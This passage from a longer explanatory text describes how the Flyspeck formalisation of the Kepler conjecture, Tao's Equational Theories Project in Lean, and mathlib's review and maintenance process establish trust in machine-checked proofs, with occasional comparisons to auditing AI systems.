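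Bauer and Nipkow's part resembles the tree of Turing machines in the S(5) proof. They rewrote Hales's Java program in Isabelle's own language and proved that it never drops a tame graph. The program may keep graphs that aren't tame, but those only create extra work in step 3. It goes through about two billion graphs and ends with a list of 18,762. Checking each step in the kernel would have taken far too long, so Isabelle translates the program into an ordinary programming language, runs it and accepts the answer. This adds the translation and the language's compiler to the trusted base.

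The linear programs are a good example of certificates. Each is a system of inequalities without squares or products of unknowns, and the team had to show that it has no solution. One example in the official account is x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x is at least 5, so 2.42x is at least 12.1, and the system has no solution. The multipliers 1 and 1.42 are the certificate. An ordinary solver called GLPK looked for such multipliers, another program adjusted them so that the unknowns cancelled exactly, and HOL Light only had to do the arithmetic. For about half the graphs, one system wasn't enough, so the software split it into cases, which brought the total to 43,078 systems.

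The nonlinear inequalities took much longer. Solovyev's method computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Suppose the goal is to prove that x − arctan(x) is positive for all x from 1 to 2. Putting the whole range into the expression gives −0.11 to 1.22, which includes negative numbers and so doesn't prove the inequality. A sharper calculation, which uses the slope at the midpoint and a bound on the curvature, gives 0.108 to 0.927. Every number in that range is positive, so the inequality holds. When the sharper calculation also fails, the program cuts the region into smaller boxes and tries again.

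An untrusted search finds the boxes, and HOL Light then checks each one. It derives every sum and product from the rules of logic instead of using the processor's built-in decimal arithmetic, which is why the formal check took 5,000 hours when an ordinary program needed about 10.

### A book as a work plan

Hales wrote a new version of the proof for the team to formalise and published it in 2012 as *Dense Sphere Packings*, which the team called the blueprint. It states every hypothesis explicitly, breaks long arguments into short lemmas and keeps its chapters as independent of one another as possible. Someone in Hanoi could take a lemma, prove it in HOL Light and send it back without understanding the rest. Hales explains that the definitions and lemma statements served as the project's specification, so no matter who wrote it, a formal proof of any lemma was progress.

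Unlike the Busy Beaver volunteers, these contributors largely knew each other. Most worked in groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi that had grants and doctoral students, and members often travelled between the three cities.

The blueprint kept changing while people worked from it. Each week Hales asked whether it would help more to improve the mathematics or to formalise what he had, and until shortly before the end he kept deciding to improve the mathematics. At one point the text reached nearly 600 pages. In 2007 the mathematician Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it, which shortened the text but lengthened the computer calculations. The new version also changed the definition of a tame graph, so Nipkow had to redo a finished enumeration.

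To keep track of lemmas as they moved around, the team gave each one a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, and used it in both the book and the HOL Light files. Keeping the book and the files consistent still took considerable effort. Because everybody worked in their own style, the project ended up with three slightly different list libraries and two definitions of a planar graph (a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines).

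### Where the parts meet

HOL Light proved that if the nonlinear inequalities hold and every tame graph is on the list, then the Kepler conjecture is true. The proof of this theorem includes the written mathematics and the linear programs. The two assumptions were established separately, so no single run of HOL Light proved the conjecture outright.

The claim about the list comes from Isabelle. No working tool could carry the proof across, so the team translated the statement into HOL Light by hand, along with every definition it depends on, and used it there as an assumption. To believe the combined result, a reader has to trust several things:

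- Isabelle's kernel, and its shortcut of running translated code.
- The match between the two sets of definitions. If "tame" were slightly broader in HOL Light than in Isabelle, the assumption would cover graphs that nobody had checked.
- The match between the two copies of the list. Both come from the same master file.
- The step from "true in Isabelle" to "true in HOL Light". Hales and colleagues argue that this is safe because the graphs have at most fifteen points. The claim could therefore be written out as one enormous but finite puzzle in true-or-false variables, which would have the same answer in either system.

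They call the hand translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error", though they add that it involved only rote copying and no mathematical reasoning. In his retrospective, Hales calls it the weakest link in the project.

The two definitions of a planar graph could have been another weak point. In Isabelle, a plane graph is any graph that a particular drawing procedure can produce, whereas the written mathematics defines planarity by a formula relating the numbers of points, lines and faces. The team proved the connection between the two in HOL Light, so nobody has to take it on trust. Hales found this work very unpleasant, because he was verifying a translation of a translation of a translation of his own old Java program, which he had written without formal proof in mind.

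The team split the nonlinear inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and proved them in many separate runs of HOL Light on Microsoft's cloud. HOL Light by design cannot pass a finished theorem from one run to another, so the team built a modified version for this one job. It computes a short fingerprint, called an MD5 hash, from each theorem's full history of definitions, types and axioms, traced back to the kernel. It accepts a theorem from another run only if the fingerprints match.

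The team then used the accepted pieces to prove the full set of inequalities exactly as the main theorem states it. That proof would have failed if any piece had been missing, which is the reason Flyspeck's completion notice gives for reassembling them.

Readers must trust the modified program, the stored fingerprints and the cloud machines. The software compares the definitions, including every constant, whereas readers must do this by eye for the Isabelle result. Someone can deliberately build two texts with the same MD5 fingerprint, so the arrangement protects better against accidents than against cheating. To guard against faulty machines, the team repeated the calculation at Radboud University in October 2014. The repeat took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

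So the one statement copied by hand left more room for doubt than 5,000 hours of computing on other people's machines. Auditors who divide up an AI system will also need their findings to match. If one team shows that a filter stops "dangerous chemistry questions", and a second team's conclusion depends on that result, both teams must mean the same questions by that phrase.

### How the team audited the result

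When the project finished, Hales said that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". The official account is a little more careful and includes a section on what an auditor should still do. Mark Adams, who managed part of the project, wrote the procedure. An auditor should run the scripts to confirm that they produce the claimed theorem, read the definitions, look for unapproved axioms, and inspect the proof assistant itself for tampering, including in how it displays results. Any trained user of HOL Light and Isabelle can do most of this without expertise in sphere packing. Adams also wrote that an auditor "must assume malicious intent", because a contributor under pressure might exploit a flaw to finish on time. Lean's manual now gives similar advice about proofs written by AI.

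The team made the final statement easy to read. Roughly, it is that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² ball centres. A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the count by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and the last term approaches zero as r grows. This wording avoids a formal definition of volume, which is complicated and would have been one more thing for readers to check.

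They also tested the definitions. The official account ends with a theorem, checked in HOL Light, that the definitions behave as expected. For instance, squaring the square root of a non-negative number gives back the number, and π is within the expected distance of the partial sums of a well-known series. Such tests don't prove that a definition is right, but they take little effort and catch gross mistakes. In the toy example, an author who had tried to prove that 3 is odd would have noticed immediately that the definition was wrong.

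Three parties ran every part of the verification: the team before the announcement, Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee of the official account. Urban was a co-author, so only the referee came from outside. Adams also exported a recording of the main proof and replayed it in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant built on the same logic. The replay takes all three bodies of calculation as assumptions, so it checks only the written mathematics, although Hales and colleagues write that it "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". Readers depend on the kernels of HOL Light and Isabelle for the calculations. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long and has had a lot of scrutiny, but well-used kernels can fail, as the soundness bug that Lean's developers fixed in 2026 shows.

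### What was wrong with the original proof

The team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalising the proof, and none of them made the theorem false.

The most serious problem concerned the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text. The original proof assumed that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons without losing any cases, but did not fully prove this. Hales, Harrison and colleagues needed about thirteen pages to complete the argument. They had noticed the gap while preparing the blueprint, when they were writing the proof out in enough detail for a machine but no machine had yet checked it. The twelve referees had been right about the theorem, but the full proof of 2006 still contained the gap.

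Formalisation also turned up a bug in the Java program that listed the tame graphs, in a shortcut that uses symmetry to save work. The bug had no effect on the original proof, because the calculation never reached the faulty code, but it made the program miss two graphs in an early draft of the blueprint. A missing graph would have left the proof incomplete, just as a missing machine would have for S(5). *Computer resources for the Kepler conjecture*, a page of code at the Annals of Mathematics, records that a 2002 version of the Java program fixed a 1998 bug that had missed "a few graphs". The page doesn't identify the bug, so it may be a different one.

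In *Flyspeck I*, Nipkow, Bauer and Schultz confirmed that the original list of 5,128 graphs was complete, and cut it to 2,771 because the rest were unnecessary.

Strictly speaking, nobody has verified the 1998 proof. The team formalised the blueprint, which uses different geometry and inequalities, and Hales and colleagues say they can't vouch for the original text or code. Similarly, if an AI developer rebuilt a system during an audit, the auditors would have good evidence about the new version but much less about the old one.

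### Whether anyone has closed the gap

The Isabelle and HOL Light parts of the proof still seem not to have been merged. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the graph classification from Isabelle into OCaml, the language in which HOL Light is written. Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand. Solovyev then built a tool for running such definitions inside HOL Light and estimated from experiments that the whole enumeration would take about 3,000 hours. Running the enumeration in HOL Light would remove the need to trust Isabelle. But none of this work was published, and in a text dated September 2022 Hales still described the merger as in progress and noted that someone needed to compare Harrison's definitions with his own. Flyspeck's code repository still refers readers to Isabelle's archive for the classification.

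Someone could instead prove the whole theorem again in a single proof assistant. In June 2026, a public list of challenge problems for Lean still marked the *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* as "Not yet solved". People and an AI model called Gauss have together written a complete Lean proof of the corresponding theorem in eight dimensions, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026). That proof was easier to formalize despite the extra dimensions, because it follows an argument by Maryna Viazovska that needs nothing like Hales's case analysis.

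Size is no longer much of an obstacle. Flyspeck's half a million lines may have been a record in 2014, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report 43.1 million in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A new proof of the Kepler conjecture would still have to prove the nonlinear inequalities, and according to the Lean problem page, mathlib lacks the tools for certified calculation that Solovyev built for HOL Light. Meanwhile, anyone who reads both Isabelle and HOL Light can compare the two sets of graph definitions, which are public.

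## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million questions in one repository

The Flyspeck team formalised a proof that Hales already had on paper. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to see whether a crowd could use a proof assistant while it was still looking for the answers. The organisers chose a problem made up of millions of small yes-or-no questions because people could work on them separately and Lean could check the answers.

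### Does one law imply another?

The questions concern magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation need not follow any of the usual rules of arithmetic. A law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements, such as x◇y = y◇x. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second.

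For example, does x◇x = x imply x◇y = y◇x? Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, answers this with a two-element magma in which a◇b is always a:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first law holds, since 0◇0 = 0 and 1◇1 = 1. The second fails, because 0◇1 = 0 but 1◇0 = 1. So the first law does not imply the second, and the table is a certificate that anyone can check.

The same table also obeys x◇y = x and x◇(y◇z) = (x◇y)◇z, and it also breaks x◇y = y, x = y and x◇y = z◇w. None of the three laws it obeys can imply any of the four it breaks, so a table with four entries refutes twelve implications. A table that obeyed 1,000 of the project's laws and broke the other 3,694 would refute nearly 3.7 million.

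Proving a "yes" requires a derivation instead. For example, the law x = y◇z implies all the others. It makes every element x equal to the same y◇z, so the magma has only one element, and every equation is true in a one-element magma.

The project covered the 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 questions. Bolan and colleagues also count each law as implying itself, which gives 8,178,279 true implications and 13,855,357 false ones. The laws include 1,496, such as x = y◇z, that allow only one element. Each of these implies all 4,694 laws, so they account for 86% of the true implications.

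To find refutations, contributors went through all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements. The Equational Theories Project's *Selected magmas* counts 178,985,294 if tables that differ only in their labels are treated as one. The search took 165 processor-hours, and 524 tables were enough to refute 13.6 million implications. There are about 3 × 10^17 tables with five elements, too many to try, so contributors looked for larger tables that follow a formula. One example, on the numbers 0 to 10, defines x◇y as the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11.

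Some implications fail only in infinite magmas. On the integers, define x◇y as 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down. This operation satisfies x = y◇((y◇(x◇z))◇z) but not x = (x◇((x◇x)◇x))◇x, whose right-hand side is 0 when x is 1. In finite magmas, the first law implies the second. The contributors therefore kept a separate tally for finite magmas.

Contributors relied heavily on automated theorem provers, existing programs that search for derivations, to prove the true implications. By 16 October 2024, only 362 of the 22 million questions were still open. Settling and formalising the rest took another six months, until 14 April 2025. Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own construction. The hardest took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

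### Deriving 22 million answers from 600,000

Lean would have taken too long to compile 22 million separate theorems. The contributors formalised 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations directly, less than 3% of the total, and derived the rest with two rules.

The first rule is transitivity. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The rule also produces refutations. If A implies B but doesn't imply C, then B can't imply C, because A would then imply C through B.

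The other rule, duality, swaps the terms on either side of every ◇, so x◇y = x becomes y◇x = x. Applying duality to both laws in a question never changes the answer.

Suppose Lean has checked only that x◇y = x implies x◇x = x, and that x◇y = x doesn't imply x◇y = y◇x. By transitivity, x◇x = x doesn't imply x◇y = y◇x, the opening example. By duality, both checked facts also hold with y◇x = x in place of x◇y = x, which makes five facts in total.

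The saving is much larger when laws are equivalent. The 1,496 laws that allow only one element all imply one another. Arranging them in a circle and proving that each implies the next takes 1,496 proofs and establishes all 2,236,520 implications among them.

These rules would spread a mistake as efficiently as a correct result. If a false proof that x◇x = x implies x = y had entered the starting set, x◇x = x would have appeared to imply all 4,694 laws, and so would every law that implies x◇x = x. So it matters that Lean's kernel checked every starting result.

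However, the kernel did not check the derivation of the remaining answers, because programs outside Lean apply the two rules. Reservoir's *Equational theories project*, an entry in a directory of Lean packages, lists a Ruby script that computes everything that follows by transitivity. Anyone who believes that all 22,028,942 questions are settled is trusting such programs as well as Lean. In the S(5) proof, by contrast, Coq itself checked that no machine was missing. Bolan and colleagues write that they could in principle prove a single Lean theorem covering the whole graph of implications, but they have not done so.

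This is a fairly small weakness. The rules are simple enough that a sceptic could write a second program and compare the results. The project's data also identify the Lean theorems behind any given answer, so a reader can check a single pair of laws without the scripts.

### From an idea to a merged proof

Contributors kept their proofs in a single repository on the code-hosting site GitHub and discussed them in a single channel on the chat service Zulip. A contribution normally went through these steps:

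1. Someone raises an idea on Zulip or GitHub, and an organiser turns it into a task.
2. A contributor claims the task by commenting on it. A script allows only one claimant at a time, who can give the task up at any point.
3. The contributor does the work and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared files.
4. Continuous integration, a set of automatic checks that run on every proposed change, compiles the project and re-checks its proofs with two further programs. Maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes, review the proposal.
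5. If everything is in order, a maintainer merges the change and the task counts as complete.

In an exchange on 6 October 2024 in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Tao suggested looking for refutations among operations given by simple linear formulas, since a program can test a law on one of these by comparing two coefficients. Four minutes later he had opened a task for this search. Within the hour, Heather Macbeth had posted a Lean proof of one such refutation to show others how to write them.

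Earlier online collaborations needed much more work from their organisers. In the Polymath projects, mathematicians worked together on research problems in blog comments and wikis, and human moderators had to review the contributions and combine them. Bolan and colleagues judged that moderators could not do this for over twenty million statements.

Tao had also led the formalisation of a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture in Lean. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, but Tao managed the tasks by hand. He listed open tasks on Zulip, recorded the first person to claim each one, and removed their name if they gave up. In the new project, scripts did this bookkeeping, which gave the organisers more time to help contributors and review their work. The team formalising Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same method.

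The rule of one claimant per task makes sense only when a machine checks the result. The bbchallenge volunteers at first wanted a second person to redo every piece, because agreement between the two results was their evidence. Once a kernel has accepted a proof, a second proof of the same statement adds little.

Contributors divided the work partly by claiming tasks, but they could also pursue their own techniques without approval. Much of the progress came from someone finding a technique that settled many implications at once. Hales had written a blueprint in advance, but this project couldn't do that because nobody yet knew the proofs. Its blueprint became a record of techniques that had worked, and a public dashboard showed how many implications were still open.

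### Precautions against proofs that cheat

Many contributors were strangers to one another, and some used AI tools. The maintainers took precautions against what they called "exploit"-based proofs, which get a result accepted without proving it.

For efficiency, Lean lets a program add a statement to its store of accepted results without sending it through the kernel. Later proofs can use that statement as if someone had proved it. To guard against this, the project ran lean4checker, which sends everything in the store through the kernel. The maintainers also used it to check that no proof relied on an axiom outside a small approved set.

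Bolan and colleagues also banned native_decide, a command that proves a statement by running compiled code, because it would have added Lean's compiler to the trusted base. They then re-checked the proofs with lean4lean, an independent checker. As far as they know, no earlier project had used it this way.

None of this protects against a wrong definition, so the maintainers had to review the definitions themselves. This was easier than in most projects because the basic definitions of a magma and a law are short.

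The kernel had many ordinary mistakes to catch. Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs contained non-trivial errors. In a master's thesis about the project, Petracci describes formalising one refutation that builds an infinite magma step by step and finding errors in the informal version.

### What went wrong

The project started with too few maintainers, and Bolan and colleagues advise others to have a team in place before inviting contributors. Reviewers were short of time, so some poor design choices got through. The proofs were still valid, so the kernel accepted them. Contributors developed their own theory of free magmas, the most general magmas that a given set of elements can generate, before noticing that mathlib already had one. By then they didn't think it was worth rewriting everything that used their version. They also put the initial list of equations into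 one file, which became unwieldy.

The scripts around Lean were another weak point, because nobody had formally verified the programs that ran the checks, extracted the results or drew the charts. Bolan and colleagues point out that a simple indexing error could have produced many false conjectures and led people to work on them. Lean would reject a bad proof of one, but only after somebody had wasted time on it. The maintainers had to find these bugs through testing and user complaints.

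Large language models also contributed little, despite early hopes. ChatGPT once suggested a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, and contributors then verified the rules. Otherwise, the models mostly helped with autocompletion and code for the web tools. Conventional theorem provers found far more proofs.

That finding is now out of date. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a catalogue of 17,282 small semigroups, which are magmas that obey the associative law. Language-model agents wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, while people chose the targets, approved the results and supplied about 1,100 prompts over three months. Conventional search has improved too. Kissas's program solved 199 of 200 problems and came sixth in a contest to determine whether one magma law implies another. The contest accepted only answers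 with a Lean-checked certificate.

### What the authors credit for its success

Bolan and colleagues list eight factors that seem to have helped. Five of them mainly concern the problem itself:

- It had a precise goal, and simple counts showed how much was left.
- People could work on a few implications with one technique and ignore the rest.
- Contributors needed little advanced mathematics and little experience with Lean.
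- The questions ranged from trivial to very hard, so a technique that failed on its target often worked on easier cases.
- Existing theorem provers could handle many of the questions without much adaptation.

The other three are more like decisions about how to run the project. The organisers kept discussion, files and checking each in a single place. Contributors built web tools for exploring the implications, including one that tests a multiplication table against all 4,694 laws as soon as someone enters it. The organisers didn't prescribe methods, so newcomers could bring techniques nobody had planned for.

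This is the participants' own explanation of one success. The similar projects they mention, bbchallenge and the PFR formalisation, also succeeded, so comparing them can't show which factors mattered most. The organisers also chose the problem because it suited crowdsourcing. The project is therefore good evidence that a crowd can finish a problem of this kind, but weaker evidence that the same workflow would succeed with a problem that is hard to divide or has no definite end. AI audits usually have both difficulties, though auditors could still copy the claim system and the shared tools.

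### A predictor that was right 99.7% of the time

Some contributors tried to predict the answers without proving anything. They trained a small neural network that received the text of two laws and returned "yes" or "no". They used 60% of the pairs for training, 20% to decide when to stop training, and 20% for testing. The network was right on 99.7% of the test pairs. At that rate it would misclassify about 66,000 of the 22 million implications.

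The network was right 99.3% of the time when trained on only 1% of the pairs, and 92.2% of the time when trained on 0.1%. When the contributors replaced the real answers with random ones, its accuracy was 49.99%, as expected from guessing.

Most of the questions are easy, so the network's score of 99.7% is less remarkable than it looks. Answering "yes" whenever the first law allows only one element, and "no" otherwise, would be right about 94.8% of the time. The contributors trained the network on the answers available on 16 October 2024, when the 362 hardest were still missing, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on the questions that took the project another six months.

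The network also gives no proof for any answer, and the overall score doesn't show which 66,000 answers are wrong. Transitivity makes this worse, because one wrong "yes" can lead to many more. Auditors likewise can't use a high average score to establish that an AI model never does something.

The predictor is a poor way to compress the results, because its compressed files take up 700 kilobytes, whereas a complete table of correct answers compresses to 40. It could be more useful for laws that nobody has studied yet. For the 57,882 laws that use ◇ exactly five times, Bolan and colleagues suggest using the predictions to choose what a theorem prover tries first. A wrong prediction would then waste some computing time but wouldn't put a false result into the graph.

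### The last finite case

When Bolan and colleagues wrote their report in December 2025, they had settled every question about finite magmas except one and its mirror image. They wanted to know whether law 677 implies law 255:

- Law 677: x = y◇(x◇((y◇x)◇y))
- Law 255: x = ((x◇x)◇x)◇x

They had an infinite magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second, and guessed that a finite one existed too. But nearly all their techniques had failed to settle the question.

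"We know remarkably little about this equation," wrote Tao (2024) in *FINITE*, a Zulip thread he opened on 5 December 2024. Two days later, the contributors knew what to look for in a finite magma that obeys law 677 but not law 255. In the multiplication table of any finite magma that obeys law 677, every row contains each element exactly once. If every column also contains the element that heads it, law 255 holds too. The contributors therefore needed a table that obeys law 677 and has at least one column that doesn't contain its own heading.

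The Equational Theories Project's *Equation 677* proves that no linear formula can produce a table that obeys law 677 but breaks law 255, which ruled out one of the project's best sources of counterexamples. The volunteers collected other magmas that obey law 677, hoping to learn how to build one that also breaks law 255. Rudi Schneider set up a shared database and wrote search software, and Bernhard Reinke and others found ways to combine small examples into larger ones. By January 2026 they had examples of about 40 sizes up to 100, but none broke law 255.

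*Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026) reports that a counterexample was announced on 7 December 2026. AI helped to find it, after volunteers had spent two years on the question. The first counterexample had 377 elements, and one with 197 followed within hours. Checking law 677 in the smaller magma means trying 197 × 197 = 38,809 pairs of elements, with four table lookups for each, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The finite case is now complete, with 820 implications that hold in every finite magma but fail in some infinite one.

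## mathlib: what people still review when a machine checks the proofs

mathlib, the shared mathematical library for Lean, has no planned end, unlike the Equational Theories Project, which could stop once its contributors had answered every question. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib in 2017 with material from Lean's core library. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines by more than 700 contributors. Anyone writing a Lean proof can cite these theorems instead of proving them again, as many projects do, including the Equational Theories Project.

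mathlib's maintainers have to keep working on their library because people keep adding to it and Lean itself keeps changing, whereas S(5) would stay proved even if the bbchallenge volunteers never touched Coq-BB5 again. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, the maintainers promise to keep all the code they accept working indefinitely. For example, Lean 4 can't run code written for Lean 3, so from late 2022 to the summer of 2023 the community converted about a million lines, partly with a translation program. They left notes at well over 5,000 places that needed a workaround, and about 1,500 of those notes were still there in 2025.

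### Why a valid proof isn't enough

Lean's kernel checks every proof in mathlib, but nothing enters the library until a maintainer approves it.

One reason people still review mathlib is to check its definitions. A sceptic who doubts the S(5) proof has 121 lines to read, however long the proof gets. But mathlib has no single final theorem, and anyone might use any of its 100,000 definitions in a new statement, which then depends on that definition being right. For example, when Schiller confirmed the final statement of the Riemann hypothesis archive, he relied on mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. So the amount people have to read grows with the library, even though the kernel checks the proofs.

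Reviewers also ask whether a definition is general enough. A calculus textbook can define derivatives for real numbers only, but mathlib's calculus also works for the p-adic numbers, so number theorists don't need a second version of the theory. Reviewers want theorems to assume as little as possible, too. If an author includes a condition that the theorem doesn't need, everyone who uses the theorem has to prove that condition first.

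New code also has to fit with the rest of the library. The Flyspeck team had to connect its two definitions of a planar graph only once, but in a permanent library such a duplicate would make extra work for every later user. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) write in *Growing Mathlib* that a piece of mathematics usually has several possible designs, some far easier to use than others, and that choosing well takes expert knowledge.

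Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, go further and argue that formal code isn't worth much if nobody uses it. Six of the seven are mathlib maintainers, so they have a stake in careful review, but they also have experience of what happens without it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions, which another team was already formalizing. That team wanted code that others could build on, so they tried to clean up the AI's version, but this was more trouble than it was worth. They threw it away and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI.

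Reviewers sometimes have to decide whether a topic belongs in the library. Lean Community's *Maintainers page* for 13 May 2026 lists a 151-line proposal about piecewise linear functions. An AI system called Aristotle had written the first proof, and the contributor had refined it with another AI system. A reviewer had recommended the proposal, and it had 58 comments, some from bots. But it was back with its author, who wanted the material for numerical methods and had asked whether such methods belonged in mathlib. A proof checker can't answer that question. Some newer libraries, such as Tau Ceti from the Lean FRO, leave judging proposals to AI reviewers.

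### From linter to maintainer

Contributors send their changes as pull requests, and each one goes through several layers of checking, starting with the cheapest.

Linters are programs that flag suspicious code. mathlib used 53 of them in 2025, and many warn authors as they type. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype that flags subtraction of natural numbers unless an assumption about positivity is in force. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop never runs out of stock and writes this as "deliveries − sales ≥ 0". If both are natural numbers, the statement is true however much the shop sells, so the kernel would accept a one-line proof that shows nothing about the shop's stock.

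Another linter looks for things that an author introduces but never uses. For example, the proof of "if n is odd and positive, then n² is odd" never needs n to be positive, so the linter flags that assumption. The author can delete it and get a theorem that also covers negative numbers. In an ordinary program, an unused variable more often means a mistake, such as a forgotten case.

Linters have found problems that both the kernel and the reviewers had missed. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes a fault in theorems tagged for Lean's simplifier, a tactic that uses them to rewrite expressions. The simplifier works from the inside out. If someone tags the theorem f(0 + x) = g(x), the simplifier turns 0 + x into x before it reaches f, so it never uses the theorem, even though the theorem is true. The first version of a linter for this fault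 found more than a hundred such theorems across the library. Some had worked when they were written and stopped working when somebody tagged another theorem in a later file, which a reviewer who read only the original file could not have foreseen.

A linter can find only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already thought of. It can also flag something that isn't a mistake, so mathlib's contributors can exempt a theorem from a particular check.

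Continuous integration then compiles the library with the change and checks for extra axioms and tampering, as it did in the Equational Theories Project. A bot called bors merges an approved change only if all the tests pass, so the main version of mathlib always compiles. Newcomers can therefore propose changes without worrying that they will break other people's proofs. A script also posts a summary for reviewers that lists renamed theorems, changes in how files depend on one another, and changes in technical debt (shortcuts that somebody will have to fix later).

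People then read the change. Anyone may review any pull request, and the project publishes review guidelines covering topics including formatting, documentation, where the code belongs and how well it is designed. The community also holds regular meetings where experienced reviewers and interested contributors go through proposals together. Baanen and colleagues see review partly as teaching, and mathlib finds its future reviewers through it.

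People who have reviewed well can join an official group of reviewers. In *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counted 54 in October, including the maintainers. A reviewer who thinks a change is ready writes "maintainer merge" in a comment, which notifies the maintainers. About one in three merged changes has had such a recommendation. The community set up this system in 2022. The organisers explained in an announcement that September (Zulip Chat Archive) that after a recommendation, a maintainer would only check how the change fits with the library as a whole and wouldn't repeat the detailed review.

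The maintainers make the final decision. Lean Community's *Mathlib maintainers* listed 28 in mid-2026, most with research-level knowledge of some field. Anyone can nominate a new maintainer, but only current maintainers can invite someone to join. Terms last two years and can normally be renewed while the person stays active. Two of the 28 work for Google DeepMind and Harmonic, which build AI systems that prove theorems. Such ties would be a serious worry in an AI audit, but they matter less here because the kernel checks the proofs regardless of who approves them and the definitions are public.

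### The queue

Compiling another thousand lines takes a little computer time, but somebody also has to read them. In 2025 mathlib had about 1,500 open pull requests, and the number was rising. Most of the people who could handle them were volunteers or had teaching and supervision to do.

The counts barely support Baanen and colleagues' claim that the number of maintainers keeps growing steadily. There were 25 maintainers in September 2022, 28 in January 2025 (Rothgang 2025, *Scaling mathlib*), 26 in October 2025 and 28 in mid-2026. The library more than doubled in size over roughly the same period. The wider group of reviewers did grow, from 49 to 54 between January and October 2025.

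According to the Mathlib Initiative, a body set up in 2025 to support the library, about 300 of the 1,500 were waiting for a reviewer, with a median wait of around two weeks. The rest were presumably waiting for their authors or for some other change to go in first. Individual proposals can wait much longer than the median. One on the project's list in 2025 had been in review for 66 days and had nobody assigned to it, despite two approvals, a reviewer's recommendation and 146 comments.

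To prevent this, the maintainers began to assign reviewers automatically. A program labels each pull request by subject and randomly picks a reviewer who knows that subject and has time. Anyone else can still take over the review. Rothgang reports that assignment keeps people from assuming that somebody else will do the work and reveals which subjects have too few reviewers. Assignment doesn't guarantee a review, so people still have to follow up on assigned pull requests that have stalled.

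Commelin and Rothgang also built a dashboard, because GitHub couldn't show how long a proposal had been waiting. GitHub shows the date of the last update, which any comment resets. The dashboard calculates the total time in review from the history of a proposal's labels. It also has separate pages for different groups. One page of Lean Community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* is for "maintainers with little time" and lists the proposals that need only their approval. Another is for contributors who want to know why nobody is reviewing their work.

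The Mathlib Initiative pays people to help with the queue. It is a programme of the charity Renaissance Philanthropy and was first funded by gifts from Alex Gerko, the founder of a trading firm. The maintainers still decide what enters the library. In the chat thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025), community member Chris Hughes worried that outsiders wouldn't understand this, because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name.

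In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Initiative aimed for 90% of review rounds to get a response within a week. Each round is timed from when a contributor submits a change, or finishes revising it, until a reviewer next responds. A change that needs six rounds, with six days of waiting in each, would therefore spend 36 days waiting even though every response came within a week.

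The Initiative doesn't seem to have announced whether it reached the target, although the roadmap promised quarterly figures. Other sources from 2026 suggest that reviewers were still under pressure. Commelin, in *The Mathlib Initiative*, a talk from January, named review times as a challenge and described new tools and editorial support. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark presented at a machine-learning conference that year, tests whether language models can judge if a pull request is ready to merge, and cites the review bottleneck as its motivation. thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, attributes part of the continuing rise in open pull requests to AI coding tools, and discusses a proposal to send AI-written contributions to a separate library. The Initiative may still have met its target, since reviewers could have become faster while the number of pull requests grew.

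Every week a script counts the known technical debt in mathlib, such as leftover notes from the Lean 4 conversion, and posts the totals to the community's chat. Baanen and colleagues warn that people tend to work on the kinds of debt the script counts and overlook other kinds. As a partial remedy, the community keeps a chat thread where anyone can add problems that are hard to count, such as unwritten rules that everyone follows or top-level folders that no longer make sense. The response-time target could have a similar effect, because a hurried comment seems to count as a response just as a careful review does. AI companies that publish a count of fixed flaws may likewise put less effort into looking for new kinds of flaws.

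### When other people build on a definition

If reviewers miss a mistake in a definition, someone may still find it later when they try to use the definition. The Flyspeck team deliberately tested its definitions by proving simple facts about them, and people who build on a library run such tests unintentionally. If the toy example's wrong definition of "odd" had entered a library, anyone who tried to prove that the square of an odd number is one more than a multiple of 8 would have failed, and would have found the mistake while looking for the reason.

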